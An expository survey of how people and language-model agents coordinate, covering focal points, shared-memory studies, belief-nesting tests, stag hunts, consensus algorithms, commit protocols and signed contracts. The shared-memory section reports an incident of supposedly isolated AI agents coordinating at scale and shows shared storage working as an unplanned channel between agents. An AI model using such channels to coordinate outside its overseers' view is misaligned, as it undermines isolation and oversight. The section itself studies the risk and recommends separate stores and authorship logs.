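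Removing the wall always yields 5. Using the light yields 10 if Alice and Bob both take "on" to mean the same animal, and −10 if they don't. If Bob guesses Alice's meaning correctly with probability q, signalling yields 20q − 10 on average, so it beats the safe choice only if q is above 0.75. Without a convention, q is one half and the average is zero.

Most models signalled anyway, and pairs of different models averaged well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently took "on" to mean a cat. This worked with another copy of Gemini, but in one game its partner, GPT-5.2, took it to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, each model justified its own choice as the usual or natural one. Some models, including Qwen3-Max, switched the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed the wall.

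Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy, and the results got worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and turned on the light in the rest. This is compatible with the high scores that Sinishaw and colleagues found among copies, because the games differ. When two copies choose from the same list, a shared tendency produces a match. Alice and Bob have different tasks, so a shared tendency helps only if the model's habits as a sender fit its habits as a receiver.

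Focal points can also compete. In another game, the players had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more than the others, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, whereas those written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Alphabetical order fails similarly between agents that use different languages. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

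As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text of general principles for all developers to put in their agents' prompts. Their handwritten version tells agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that an equivalent convention could replace. A version found by automated search is about two-thirds shorter and recommends actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have.

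With the handwritten text, the models consistently removed the wall and collected 5. Across nine games, the text lowered the failure rate of Grok 4.1 Fast in six and that of GPT-5.2 in five. It helped much less when the models wrote programs to play for them. In games where agents could have built up a convention during play, it made them too cautious, and they kept taking the safe option.

Developers still have to agree on the text, so the method moves part of the coordination problem from the agents to the people who build them. But in the game with the wall, Alice does not need to know that Bob has the text. Once the wall is gone, she only needs Bob to name the animal he sees.

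### A store that nobody described as shared

Agents can also coordinate through records that other agents have left. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model shared a key-value store, where an agent can save a value under a name and look it up later. The prompts described the store as a place for the agent's own intermediate results and did not mention other agents.

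Two of the four agents had ordinary arithmetic problems, and the other two each had half of a joint problem. In one run, one of these two had to add the digits of 861298, which gives C_B = 34, and the other had to add the digits of 659838, which gives C_A = 39. Both had to report C_A × C_B = 1326, but neither had the other's number. At first, the answer was only distributed knowledge between them.

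Abrahamsson and colleagues built the environment twice, with a second researcher working from a written protocol. For GPT-6 Astra, the results out of 50 runs in each version were:

| Store | Prompt says to check it again | Runs in which an agent read another's entry | Runs in which both answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
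| Private | Yes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Private | No | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With private stores, each agent had the same prompt and commands but could see only its own entries. The fall from 49 and 47 to zero therefore shows that the shared store made joint success possible.

The instruction in the second column was the clause "check your workspace again before submitting", which is ordinary advice about checking one's work. It mattered because every agent with half of the joint problem looked at the store at the beginning, when it was empty. With the clause, almost all of them looked again after their partner had saved a result, and found it. Without the clause, none listed the entries again after that point, and fewer saved their own results.

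The agents do not seem to have been writing for each other. With the clause, GPT-6 Astra saved its half in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private. Abrahamsson and colleagues also searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents from several models that had half of a joint problem and read another agent's entry. Only 21 referred to any other party, and none of these was a GPT-6 Astra agent. A lookup returned a value without an author, so the agent reading it could not tell whether it came from another agent, an operator or another program.

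Agents can therefore succeed at this kind of task without mutual awareness, let alone common knowledge. Each agent needed its partner's number, but it could submit the right answer whether or not its partner did. If a correct answer from only one of them did serious harm, each would also have to know that the other had read its number, and reading left no trace in the store. Receipts would not solve this problem, just as they do not solve it for the two generals. A success rate of 49 in 50 is consistent with this, because it is an average and not a guarantee.

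The rate also varied widely between models. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents read each other's entries in all 40 valid runs of the first version, while Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so in 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents in none of 100. The last two models rarely or never saved their halves, so their partners seldom had anything to find. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put the missing numbers into the store beforehand, both models used them and succeeded in at least 48 of 50 runs.

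The task's wording made coordination easier by giving agents a ready-made convention, the names C_A and C_B, for saving and looking up the numbers. When the second researcher wrote new instructions that let agents choose their own names, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs. The researcher also used a lower reasoning setting, so the wording may not be the only cause. Groups that mix different models have not been tested.

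The study followed an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents meant to be isolated from one another coordinated on a large scale. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend that operators treat any storage that several agents can use as a communication channel. Agents that are not meant to cooperate should have separate stores. Where sharing is intended, a log should record who wrote each entry.

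## How language-model agents coordinate when they can talk

Agents that can message each other can announce what they know and what they plan to do, but they can still fail to coordinate. An agent may lack information that the task requires, have the information but misjudge what the others know or will do, or know the right procedure but carry it out badly. The impossibility theorems concern only missing information, so when language models fail to coordinate in an experiment, the cause may have nothing to do with common knowledge.

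People misjudge each other too, and a game about two colleagues shows how badly.

### The Canteen Dilemma

Two colleagues, A and B, take different buses to work and always arrive ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. Without talking, each goes either to the canteen or to their office. They do best if they meet in the canteen, slightly less well if both go to their offices, and very badly if one goes to the canteen and the other to their office. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to their office.

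It seems safe to go to the canteen at 8:10, but colleagues who want to rule out ending up in different places can reason backwards from 9:00:

1. At 9:00, A goes to the office.
2. At 8:50, A knows that B came at 8:40 or 9:00. If B came at 9:00, B is in the office. The canteen is not safe, so A goes to the office.
3. At 8:40, A knows that B came at 8:30 or 8:50. If B came at 8:50, B is in the office, by step 2. So A goes to the office.
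4. The same reasoning applies at 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10.

Always going to the office is the only plan that never separates them. If A goes to the canteen after arriving at a certain time, B must go there when arriving ten minutes later, A must go when arriving ten minutes after that, and so on until one of them must go to the canteen after 9:00, when it is forbidden.

The arrival times do the work of the generals' messages. Suppose A arrives at 8:10 and B at 8:20. With A's time first, the chain of situations is:

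8:10, 8:20 —B— 8:30, 8:20 —A— 8:30, 8:40 —B— 8:50, 8:40 —A— 8:50, 9:00

It takes four steps to reach a situation in which someone is late. The fact that both arrived before 9:00 is therefore shared knowledge to depth 3, but not common knowledge.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, had 802 people play this game, 680 of them online and the rest students in Denmark. The online players began with $10 and lost some of it in each round, depending on the pair's choices and how certain they said they were that their colleague would make the same choice. At the highest certainty, a player lost 1 cent if both chose the canteen, 2 cents if both chose the office, and $9.21 if they made different choices. Two players who always chose the office could keep $9.80 each after ten rounds. If both instead went to the canteen whenever they arrived before 9:00, they would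 make different choices in one round in six on average.

The online players kept $2.36 on average. Across the experiments, people chose the canteen about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. When one of the pair arrived at 8:50, the two made different choices in almost half of the rounds. Experience hardly changed these choices. After the game, fewer than 4% said that no arrival time would be safe even if the colleagues could agree on one beforehand, and 89% said that for someone arriving at 8:10, it was common knowledge that both had come before 9:00.

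The 89% may partly reflect the everyday meaning of "common knowledge", as Bolander and colleagues acknowledge. The canteen was also often a sensible choice given how others played. Someone who arrived at 8:40 had roughly a 70% chance of finding their colleague there. The players' mistake was to be certain that others would behave as they did, when this was only usually true.

### Questions about nested beliefs

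To follow the reasoning in the canteen game, a language model must keep track of what one agent believes about another's beliefs. Researchers usually test this with stories and questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", which has four levels. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang et al., 2026) points out that such wording can make the problem look harder than it is. If all four people watched someone move the cake and saw each other watching, that one event determines the answer at every level. A public event gives people common knowledge in the same way, without their having to work through the levels one by one.

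A question of this kind tests four levels only if each level depends on a different event. You et al. found that 2.5% of the four-level questions in an earlier test, Hi-ToM, met this condition. They wrote a new test, HopToM, in which every main question meets it, and gave it to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models answered directly, their average accuracy was 73.5% at one level and 20.0% at four. When they could reason first, it was 60.5% at four levels and 57.9% at five. People answered only a third of the questions correctly, but unlike the models, they could not reread the stories.

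Many errors came from stopping too early. You et al. examined the wrong answers that two smaller models gave to questions with four levels of nested belief. For Gemma 4 31B, 75% of these were the correct answer to a question with fewer levels, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. For Qwen3-32B, the figure was 50%.

A method called HopTrace splits the work between the model and an ordinary program. The model only lists the events, noting who saw each one and who knew that they had seen it, and the program then looks up the answer. With reasoning switched on, this raised average accuracy to 83.2% at four levels and 85.8% at five. The program correctly answered all 90 questions for which You and colleagues gave it correct lists, so the remaining errors on those questions came from the models' lists.

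*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tested models on the muddy children puzzle and variants of it with ten agents. If each child sees all the others, a formula gives the answer: when k children are muddy and the father says that at least q are, the muddy ones realize they are muddy in round k − q + 1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen3 model scored almost perfectly on such puzzles, even when the story was about gymnasts who learn which of the others have reached a final.

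The formula fails if each agent sees only a random selection of the others. On these puzzles the three models scored between 0.34 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The prompt still contained everything needed for the answer. At least eight of the ten agents had the feature in question, which leaves only 56 possible situations, and a short program can narrow these down round by round. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the high scores came from recognising a familiar pattern. But the puzzles with partial views are also harder, which could explain part of the drop, and newer models may do better.

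Reasoning more deeply about a partner does not always improve coordination. Suppose two robots block each other on the left side of a corridor, and each must decide whether to move right. If each expects the other to stay put, both move right and block each other again, whereas they would pass if only one of them reasoned this way. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes the general problem that an agent reasoning k levels deep assumes its partner reasons k − 1 levels deep, which may be false. The paper recommends that agents adjust to their partner's actual depth of reasoning.

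### Telling agents that some messages are hidden

El Mir and colleagues ran a four-player stag hunt in which everyone got 10 if all four hunted the stag. Before choosing, each agent broadcast one word, which did not commit it to any choice. The researchers varied who could see these words. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, the hub agent saw every word, and the others saw only the hub's.

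They ran each arrangement in two versions. In one, the prompt told agents which words they could see. In the other, the program hid the same words without saying so. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted the stag, over 20 games of five rounds each:

| Who sees the words | Agents know about the limits | Agents do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all | 70% | 100% |
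| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Who sees which messages affects what the agents know about each other's knowledge. Suppose all four broadcast "stag". If the program shows every agent every word in every round, it is common knowledge that they all said it. In the ring, each agent misses one word, so the four have distributed knowledge that everyone said "stag", but no single agent knows it. In the star, the hub knows that everyone said "stag". But if it realises that the others have received only the hub's word, it has reason to doubt that they will hunt, and so a reason not to hunt itself.

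In this game, an agent should hunt only if it thinks there is at least a 0.3 chance that all three others will hunt. If it treats their choices as independent and gives each partner the same chance of hunting, that chance must be at least 0.67, because small doubts about each partner add up.

The two versions also differed in whether the prompt gave the number of players. El Mir and colleagues left it out when they hid words without telling the agents, so an agent in the ring could take itself and its two neighbours for the whole group. This was hard to avoid, since an agent that knew there were four players could have noticed that a word was missing. A fairer comparison would also leave the number out of the prompt that discloses the limits.

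The prompts that disclosed the limits also asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and added, "Is it safe to cooperate?" In the undisclosed version, agents never saw what the hidden players had done in earlier rounds. Such differences can affect cooperation. In the top row of the table, it was 70% in one version and 100% in the other, although no words were hidden in either.

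The wording does not explain everything. Among agents that knew about the limits, full cooperation fell from 70% to 5% in the ring and to 0% in the star. Among agents that did not know, hiding the same words left full cooperation unchanged in the ring and lowered it by 20 percentage points in the star. The results suggest that knowing about the limits reduces cooperation more than the limits themselves do. They do not show that hiding the limits is safe, because an agent that is unaware of a fourth player can't allow for the chance that this player will take the hare.

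El Mir and colleagues also tested what happens when one agent always broadcasts "stag" and then takes the hare. The main group was Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, all now old models. In each game, a program replaced one of them and played the liar. The honest agents hunted the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% of the time in the second, after they had seen the liar's choice.

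Hunting the stag was now pointless, because the hunt fails if even one player goes for the hare. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to the hare permanently, but Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting the stag. In one game, Qwen wrote in the fifth round that a player had repeatedly said one thing and done another. But it hunted the stag again, because the latest messages sounded cooperative and it wrongly predicted that the others would join in.

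### When everyone hears everything

Agents face other obstacles besides hidden words. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested models on the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

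With no messages and simultaneous moves, groups of GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Philosophers that moved at random deadlocked in only 13%, because they seldom all did the same thing. (They also ate less than the GPT-5.2 agents.) The researchers then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Condition | Runs with a deadlock |
|---|---|
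| No messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| No messages, but an instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| No messages, but a rule for which fork to take first | 0% |

In the conditions with messages, every message reached every agent before anyone moved. After one round, the agents knew each other's announcements, but they had all written them at the same time. If all five had announced the left fork, at least one had to change its plan, and none of them knew which would. With three rounds, the agents could see each other's revised plans and respond.

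Even then, the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time, so common knowledge of everyone's announcements does not establish common knowledge of how everyone will act.

The rule in the last row had even-numbered philosophers reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left. It gave the agents a procedure that works if they all follow it, but no information about each other's moves. They followed it well enough to avoid every deadlock, so the model's 90% failure rate did not come from an inability to carry out a solution. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested these remedies on a single model, with only 20 to 30 runs per condition, so the advantage of three rounds over one may not carry over to other models.

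### Agreeing on a number

Agents have an easier task when they only have to settle on a common value, since any of several values will do. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a random whole number from 0 to 50 and no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposed number and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if they all ended with the same number and it was one of the starting numbers.

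When every agent is honest, they can agree on a number at once if each proposes its own number, switches to the lowest on the list, and votes to stop. Yet groups of 4, 8 or 16 Qwen3 agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs, and larger groups did worse. Most of the failed runs ran out of time without an agreement. The model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the one with 8 billion in 15.8%.

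Each of these agents saw all the proposals, but they had no shared rule for choosing among them. Their prompt included an instruction to look at what most agents were proposing, which is little help when the starting numbers are all different. An agent could choose the lowest number, the highest or one near the middle, and had to guess which the others would choose. The success rates alone don't show how often agents guessed wrongly and how often they failed to stick to a sensible choice.

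When the prompt warned that some agents might be malicious, the larger model succeeded in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without the warning, although all the agents were honest in both cases. The prompt without the warning assured the agents that everyone was honest, so the 16-point gap may come partly from this reassurance. When Berdoz and colleagues added real saboteurs to eight honest agents, success became even rarer, mostly because the saboteurs kept the group from finishing. They seldom got it to stop on a bad result.

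Both Qwen3 models are small, and the difference between them suggests that much larger models would do better at this game. But size alone doesn't guarantee success, since the far stronger models in the dining philosophers experiment also often failed when they had no common procedure.

### Adding a classical algorithm

Agreement in the presence of liars is an old problem in distributed computing. If every agent can reach every other directly and messages arrive on time, an algorithm that guarantees agreement exists exactly when the total number of agents N and the number of Byzantine agents B satisfy

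N ≥ 3B + 1

Anand and Pappas (2026, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*) tested whether language-model agents succeed within this range. They used 15 honest agents, for which the condition allows up to seven liars, and ran them on Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model than those Berdoz and colleagues used. The agents again had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, but this time any number was acceptable, the game lasted a fixed number of rounds, and each agent saw only the previous round's proposals.

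Even with no liars, the agents reached agreement in only 70% to 90% of runs, depending on how many rounds they had. With six liars, they never agreed in ten runs each of 10, 20 and 30 rounds. These failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that some algorithm succeeds but not that every way of choosing numbers does.

Anand and Pappas then added one step from a classical algorithm. Before an agent saw the proposals, a program sorted them and removed the B lowest and B highest, where B was the number of liars. The agents now agreed in nearly every run.

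Even with no liars present, agreement rose from 60% to 100% when the program removed the six highest and six lowest proposals. Each agent then saw only a few numbers from the middle of the list, which were close together, so the agents' next proposals were too. The original failure therefore arose partly because the honest agents could not settle on a number themselves.

This success was observed in experiments and is not guaranteed. The classical algorithm also fixes how each agent calculates its next number from the remaining ones, whereas here the language model still chose it. The liars were also easy to filter out because they pushed towards 0 or 50, the values that the program removes. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer liar could get past the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. In a network where agents could reach only some of the others, the honest agents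 agreed in most runs with up to four liars even without the filter, and removing extreme values helped little.

### Two programmers who can't see each other's work

All three causes of failure appear when stronger models do more complicated joint work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, and the two features often required changes to the same lines. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time, with every message arriving immediately. At the end, the researchers merged the two copies and ran tests for both features.

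Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that had to write both features. The pairs spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which made their edits conflict less often but did not significantly raise their success rate. In one case the agents divided up the lines of code correctly but never discussed which values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

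The researchers read the records of 50 failures and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent explained its plan, but the other worked as if it hadn't |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | An agent left a question unanswered or did not pass on what its partner needed |

These correspond roughly to poor reasoning about others, poor execution and missing information. The shares depend on the researchers' judgement, and a single failure can have several causes. Still, the agents' failure to tell each other something was the main problem in only about a quarter of these cases.

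Broken promises did extra harm because the agents could not inspect each other's copies of the code. In one task, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on the report, but the merged program did not contain the check. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents include evidence in such reports, such as the first line of a new function, and test the combined code before declaring it safe.

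## Protocols for making a joint commitment and proving it

Some of those coding agents promised changes they never made, and their partners could not check whether they had made them. Agents that trade for different owners need firmer promises. Suppose a buyer wants a boat from a boatbuilder for $40,000 and an engine for it from a dealer for $10,000. Each seller has to adapt its product to the other's, so none of the three wants to go ahead unless the other two do. All three act through AI agents, and "the buyer", "the boatbuilder" and "the dealer" below mean these agents. They need a way to ensure that either all three commit to the deal or all three abandon it.

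### Two-phase commit

Database designers have the same problem when one transaction changes records on several machines. Their standard solution, two-phase commit, appears in the 1978 notes by Jim Gray from which Halpern and Moses took the two generals. One party acts as coordinator, in this case the buyer:

1. The buyer sends both sellers the full terms and asks whether they can go ahead.
2. A seller that can't go ahead answers "no" and drops the deal. A seller that can reserves its goods, saves its vote to disk and answers "yes". After that it may not back out on its own.
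3. If both sellers answer "yes", the buyer writes "commit" to its disk. If either answers "no" or doesn't answer in time, the buyer writes "abandon". This record settles the matter for all three.
4. The buyer sends the decision to both sellers and repeats it until each has acknowledged it.

Now suppose the boatbuilder votes "yes" and the buyer then crashes. The boatbuilder can't sell the boat to someone else, because the buyer may have written "commit" and told the dealer. It can't start work either, because the dealer may have voted "no". It can ask the dealer, and there are three possible outcomes:

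- The dealer has heard the decision. The boatbuilder follows it.
- The dealer voted "no", or has not voted and now refuses. Both abandon the deal, since the buyer cannot have written "commit" without the dealer's "yes".
- The dealer voted "yes" and has heard nothing since. Both must wait for the buyer.

When the buyer restarts, it reads its disk. If it finds "commit", it sends that decision again, and if it finds no decision, it abandons the deal. However long the crash lasts, no party abandons a deal that another has carried out, but some parties may have to wait, and the boat may sit in reserve for weeks.

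The impossibility results for the generals still hold. Dawn forces each general to decide, since one who has not attacked by then has stayed in camp, but a seller can remain undecided. If the buyer never recovers, the dealer may have committed while the boatbuilder waits forever.

### What each message adds

Let φ be the fact that all three parties are ready to commit. Once both sellers have voted "yes", φ is distributed knowledge, because each party knows about its own readiness. The messages then spread this knowledge:

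| Messages that have arrived | State of knowledge |
|---|---|
| The buyer's request | Each seller knows the terms the buyer proposes |
| Both "yes" votes | The buyer knows φ |
| "Commit", at one seller | That seller knows φ, and knows that the buyer knows it |
| "Commit", at both sellers | Everyone knows φ (Eφ) |
| Both acknowledgements | The buyer knows Eφ, but the sellers do not |

Even after the last step, E²φ does not hold, because the boatbuilder can't tell whether the dealer has received the decision. The buyer could announce that both sellers have acknowledged it, and E²φ would hold once the announcement arrived. The deal doesn't need E²φ, though, because a party can safely commit as soon as it knows φ and the buyer's decision. Hadzilacos, in *A knowledge theoretic analysis of atomic commitment protocols* (1987), showed that two-phase commit reaches the decision to commit with the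 minimum knowledge necessary.

A more modest use of the acknowledgements is to let the buyer delete its record of the decision once both sellers have acknowledged it. Halpern and Moses mention a similar case, in which a sender keeps a copy of each data packet until it knows that the packet has arrived.

If every crashed agent eventually recovers and every message eventually gets through if it is resent enough times, the decision to commit is eventual common knowledge as soon as the buyer writes it down. All three will then eventually carry out the deal, though nobody can say when.

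### Shorter waits

Three-phase commit adds a step between the vote and the decision. The buyer tells both sellers that everyone voted "yes", waits for their acknowledgements and only then sends "commit". A seller that receives "commit" therefore knows that everyone knows φ.

If the buyer crashes, the sellers compare what they have heard. If neither has heard the result of the vote, the buyer cannot have committed, so they can abandon the deal. If either has heard it, both can commit. This lets them decide without waiting for the buyer, but they must be sure that a silent party has crashed. Suppose only the dealer has heard the result, and the connection between the two sellers then fails. If each assumes the other has crashed, the dealer commits and the boatbuilder abandons the deal.

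A deadline can also end the waiting if messages have a known maximum delay. Suppose a message takes at most five minutes, the agents' clocks differ by at most one minute, and the sellers' reservations expire at 5:00. Sending the decision by 4:54 allows for the delay and the clock difference, but it doesn't protect against a crash. If the buyer crashes after telling only the dealer, the dealer commits and the boatbuilder's reservation expires.

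To prevent this, each seller can forward the decision to the other as soon as it arrives. The buyer must then send the decision by 4:49, which leaves time for two messages and the difference between clocks. This works if no message gets lost and at most one agent crashes. After a crash, the buyer must also ask the sellers what happened before it acts on its own record. Simultaneous agreement needs t + 1 rounds of messages when up to t agents may crash, so tolerating one crash takes two rounds.

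### Commitment and consensus

In consensus, agents must agree on one value that one of them proposed. The protocol can continue without a crashed agent, and often a majority is enough. In a joint commitment every party has a veto, so the buyer and the dealer cannot outvote the boatbuilder and take the boat.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a consensus protocol for language models. Worker agents answer a user's question, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria. Each evaluator then combines all the scores with a kind of median that a dishonest minority cannot easily distort, and reports the answer that comes out best. The protocol is designed to overrule a minority, which would defeat the purpose in the boat deal.

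Consensus can still help with a commitment. If five servers run a consensus protocol to record the buyer's decision, the sellers can learn it even when the buyer and two of the servers are down. But the deal needs all three votes.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one agent may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the remaining agents reach consensus. Their result still allows protocols that never produce conflicting decisions but might run forever, and randomized protocols that finish with probability 1.

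Nobody can tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Jo avoids this problem by assuming a known limit on message delays, and advises generous time limits because models differ in how long they take to answer.

### What a signature proves

So far we have assumed that the parties follow the rules. But a dishonest buyer could tell the dealer "commit" and the boatbuilder "abandon", and a dishonest boatbuilder could vote "yes" and then sell the boat to someone else. Parties with different interests therefore want evidence of what the others have promised.

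A digital signature is a piece of data that an agent computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document. If the boatbuilder signs its vote, the buyer can later prove that the boatbuilder promised the boat. But the signature doesn't show the boatbuilder that the vote arrived, and it doesn't bind the buyer or the dealer to anything. The buyer could use the signed vote to bargain with other boatbuilders while this one keeps the boat in reserve.

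A signed receipt from the buyer would show the boatbuilder that its vote had arrived. But the buyer wouldn't know whether the receipt had arrived, just as the general who sends the latest confirmation never knows whether it got through.

The parties can avoid a deal that binds only one of them by making the contract take effect only when all three have signed. But if the dealer signs last, it can keep the complete contract to itself. It can then destroy the contract if engines become more expensive, or produce it and insist on the sale if they become cheaper. Until the dealer produces the contract, the buyer and the boatbuilder can't rely on the dealer being bound, so the commitment is not yet shared.

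### Swapping signatures fairly

An exchange of signatures is fair if it always ends with either both parties or neither having the other's signature. Even and Yacobi showed in 1980 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee this to two parties without a third party.

Suppose the buyer and the boatbuilder follow a fixed protocol and every message arrives. At the start, neither can produce a contract signed by the other, and at the end both can. Some message must be the first that enables either of them to do so. Only its receiver learns anything from it, so the receiver can now produce the signed contract while the sender still cannot. A dishonest receiver can stop at this point. Agreeing to send both signatures at the same moment doesn't help, since a dishonest party can wait for the other's message before sending its own.

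The generals fail because their messenger is unreliable, but this argument holds even with perfectly reliable messengers. In 1999 Pagnia and Gärtner argued that if fair exchange were possible without a trusted third party, consensus could be solved in circumstances where Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had shown that no protocol can solve it.

A trusted third party makes the exchange easy. The buyer and both sellers send their signed contracts to an escrow agent, which sends everyone the full set once it has all three. If one is missing at the deadline, the agent destroys the others. This is two-phase commit with signatures as votes and the escrow agent as coordinator, so a crash at the wrong moment still makes everyone wait. The parties must also trust the agent not to favour one of them. If the agent also holds the $50,000 and pays the sellers when the goods arrive, the sellers know that the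 money is there and the buyer doesn't pay for a mere promise.

In "optimistic" protocols, the parties exchange signatures directly and call on the third party only if someone stops before the exchange is complete.

A third party can create full common knowledge of a contract. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* (Halpern and Pass, 2017) gives an example in which a contract takes effect at noon only if attorneys receive all the signatures by 11:30. If there is a global clock and the attorneys' messages are known to arrive within five minutes, then at noon it is common knowledge that the contract is in force.

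Without a third party, two agents can make the exchange approximately fair by doing it gradually. Suppose each encrypts its signature with a 100-bit key, and they take turns revealing one bit of their keys. If one stops early, it is at most one bit ahead, so it needs about half as many guesses as the other to find the rest of the key it needs.

Each party needs a way to check that the bits are genuine, and both need similar computing power. A party with 1,000 times the other's power could stop sending bits when the remaining search would take it an hour. The other would then need at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to finish its search.

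The parties can also sign a series of statements, each of which makes a judge one percentage point more likely to enforce the contract. A party that stops early gains at most one percentage point. Raising the probability from 0 to 100% takes 100 steps, as with the generals' secret threshold.

### What a public ledger adds

A blockchain is a ledger without a central keeper. Every participant has its own copy of a growing list of entries, and the copies can differ for a while near the end. Halpern and Pass analyse what agents know when they use such a ledger. They call an agent honest if it has followed the protocol ever since it joined, and they rely on two properties:

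- T-consistency: if an honest agent has an entry with at least T later entries after it, every honest agent has that entry in the same place, now and at all later times.
- Δ-weak growth: if an honest agent's ledger has N entries, then every honest agent's ledger has at least N entries from Δ later onwards.

Suppose T is 6, Δ is ten minutes, and the contract with all three signatures is entry 100. At noon the buyer's ledger reaches 106 entries. By consistency, the contract is now permanently in both sellers' copies too. But the dealer's copy may have only 103 entries, and the dealer cannot rely on the last six, which would include the contract. By weak growth, the dealer's copy will have at least 106 entries by 12:10, which is enough for the dealer to know that the contract is settled.

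As far as the dealer knows at 12:10, the boatbuilder may need until 12:20. As with R2 and D2, the same doubt returns at every level, so the contract does not become common knowledge. They reach something like ε-common knowledge, with Δ in place of ε. Within Δ, all honest agents will know from then on that within Δ all honest agents will know from then on, and so on, that the contract is settled in their ledgers. Halpern and Pass prove that a protocol yields this state if and only if it guarantees that whatever is settled for one honest agent will be settled for all of them once Δ has passed, and will remain so.

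The words "from then on" are there because agents join and leave. An insurer that joins a month later will also find the contract and know that the others have it.

No known blockchain protocol guarantees these properties. The original one, which Bitcoin uses, provides them with high probability if, roughly, a majority of the participants are honest and the difficulty of adding entries suits the longest delay on the network. So there must be a limit on delay, as Halpern and Moses's result about ε-common knowledge requires. The probability applies to the protocol as a whole, before it runs, so an agent may later learn that a particular run has gone wrong.

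Signing a contract requires more than recording it, and Halpern and Pass use a small game to show what else is needed. Two players want to sign, but only after a certain event appears in the ledger. In the boat deal, this event might be the hull's registration. Both gain if both sign in time, but a player who signs alone or without the event suffers an infinite loss. A judge checks the timing against their own copy of the ledger.

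If the time limit is at least 2Δ, each player can safely sign as soon as the event is settled in its own copy, provided the other does the same. The other player will see the event within Δ, and the judge cannot have seen it more than Δ earlier. If Δ is ten minutes, the limit must be at least twenty.

Here the players sign outside the ledger. If they sign by adding entries to it, they also need a guarantee that an honest agent's entry will appear within a known time. If the contract measures the deadline in ledger entries instead of minutes, they need a limit on how fast the ledger can grow, since other people's entries could otherwise bring the deadline before a signature appears. With these guarantees the players no longer need the judge, because anyone can see from the ledger whether the contract is in force.

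The buyer and the sellers could use such a ledger in place of an escrow agent. Each adds its signature, and the contract takes effect if all three signatures appear by a certain entry. The last to sign can still wait and watch prices until the deadline, but it can't complete the contract in secret. The parties have to trust that most of the ledger's participants are honest, rather than trust a single agent, and they can't use the ledger to check whether the engine runs. They should also wait until the deadline entry is settled, because before that their copies of the ledger may differ on whether the last signature came in time.

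### Messages between agents: A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different developers give each other tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google launched it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, and the first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026.

Suppose the buyer orders the boat through A2A. It sends a message, and the boatbuilder's server normally replies with a task, which then moves through states such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". The reply shows the buyer that the order arrived. Without a reply, the buyer can't tell whether the order or the reply got lost, so it may want to send the order again. A2A allows servers to detect duplicates by checking each message's identifier but doesn't require it, so a buyer that resends its order could end up with two boats.

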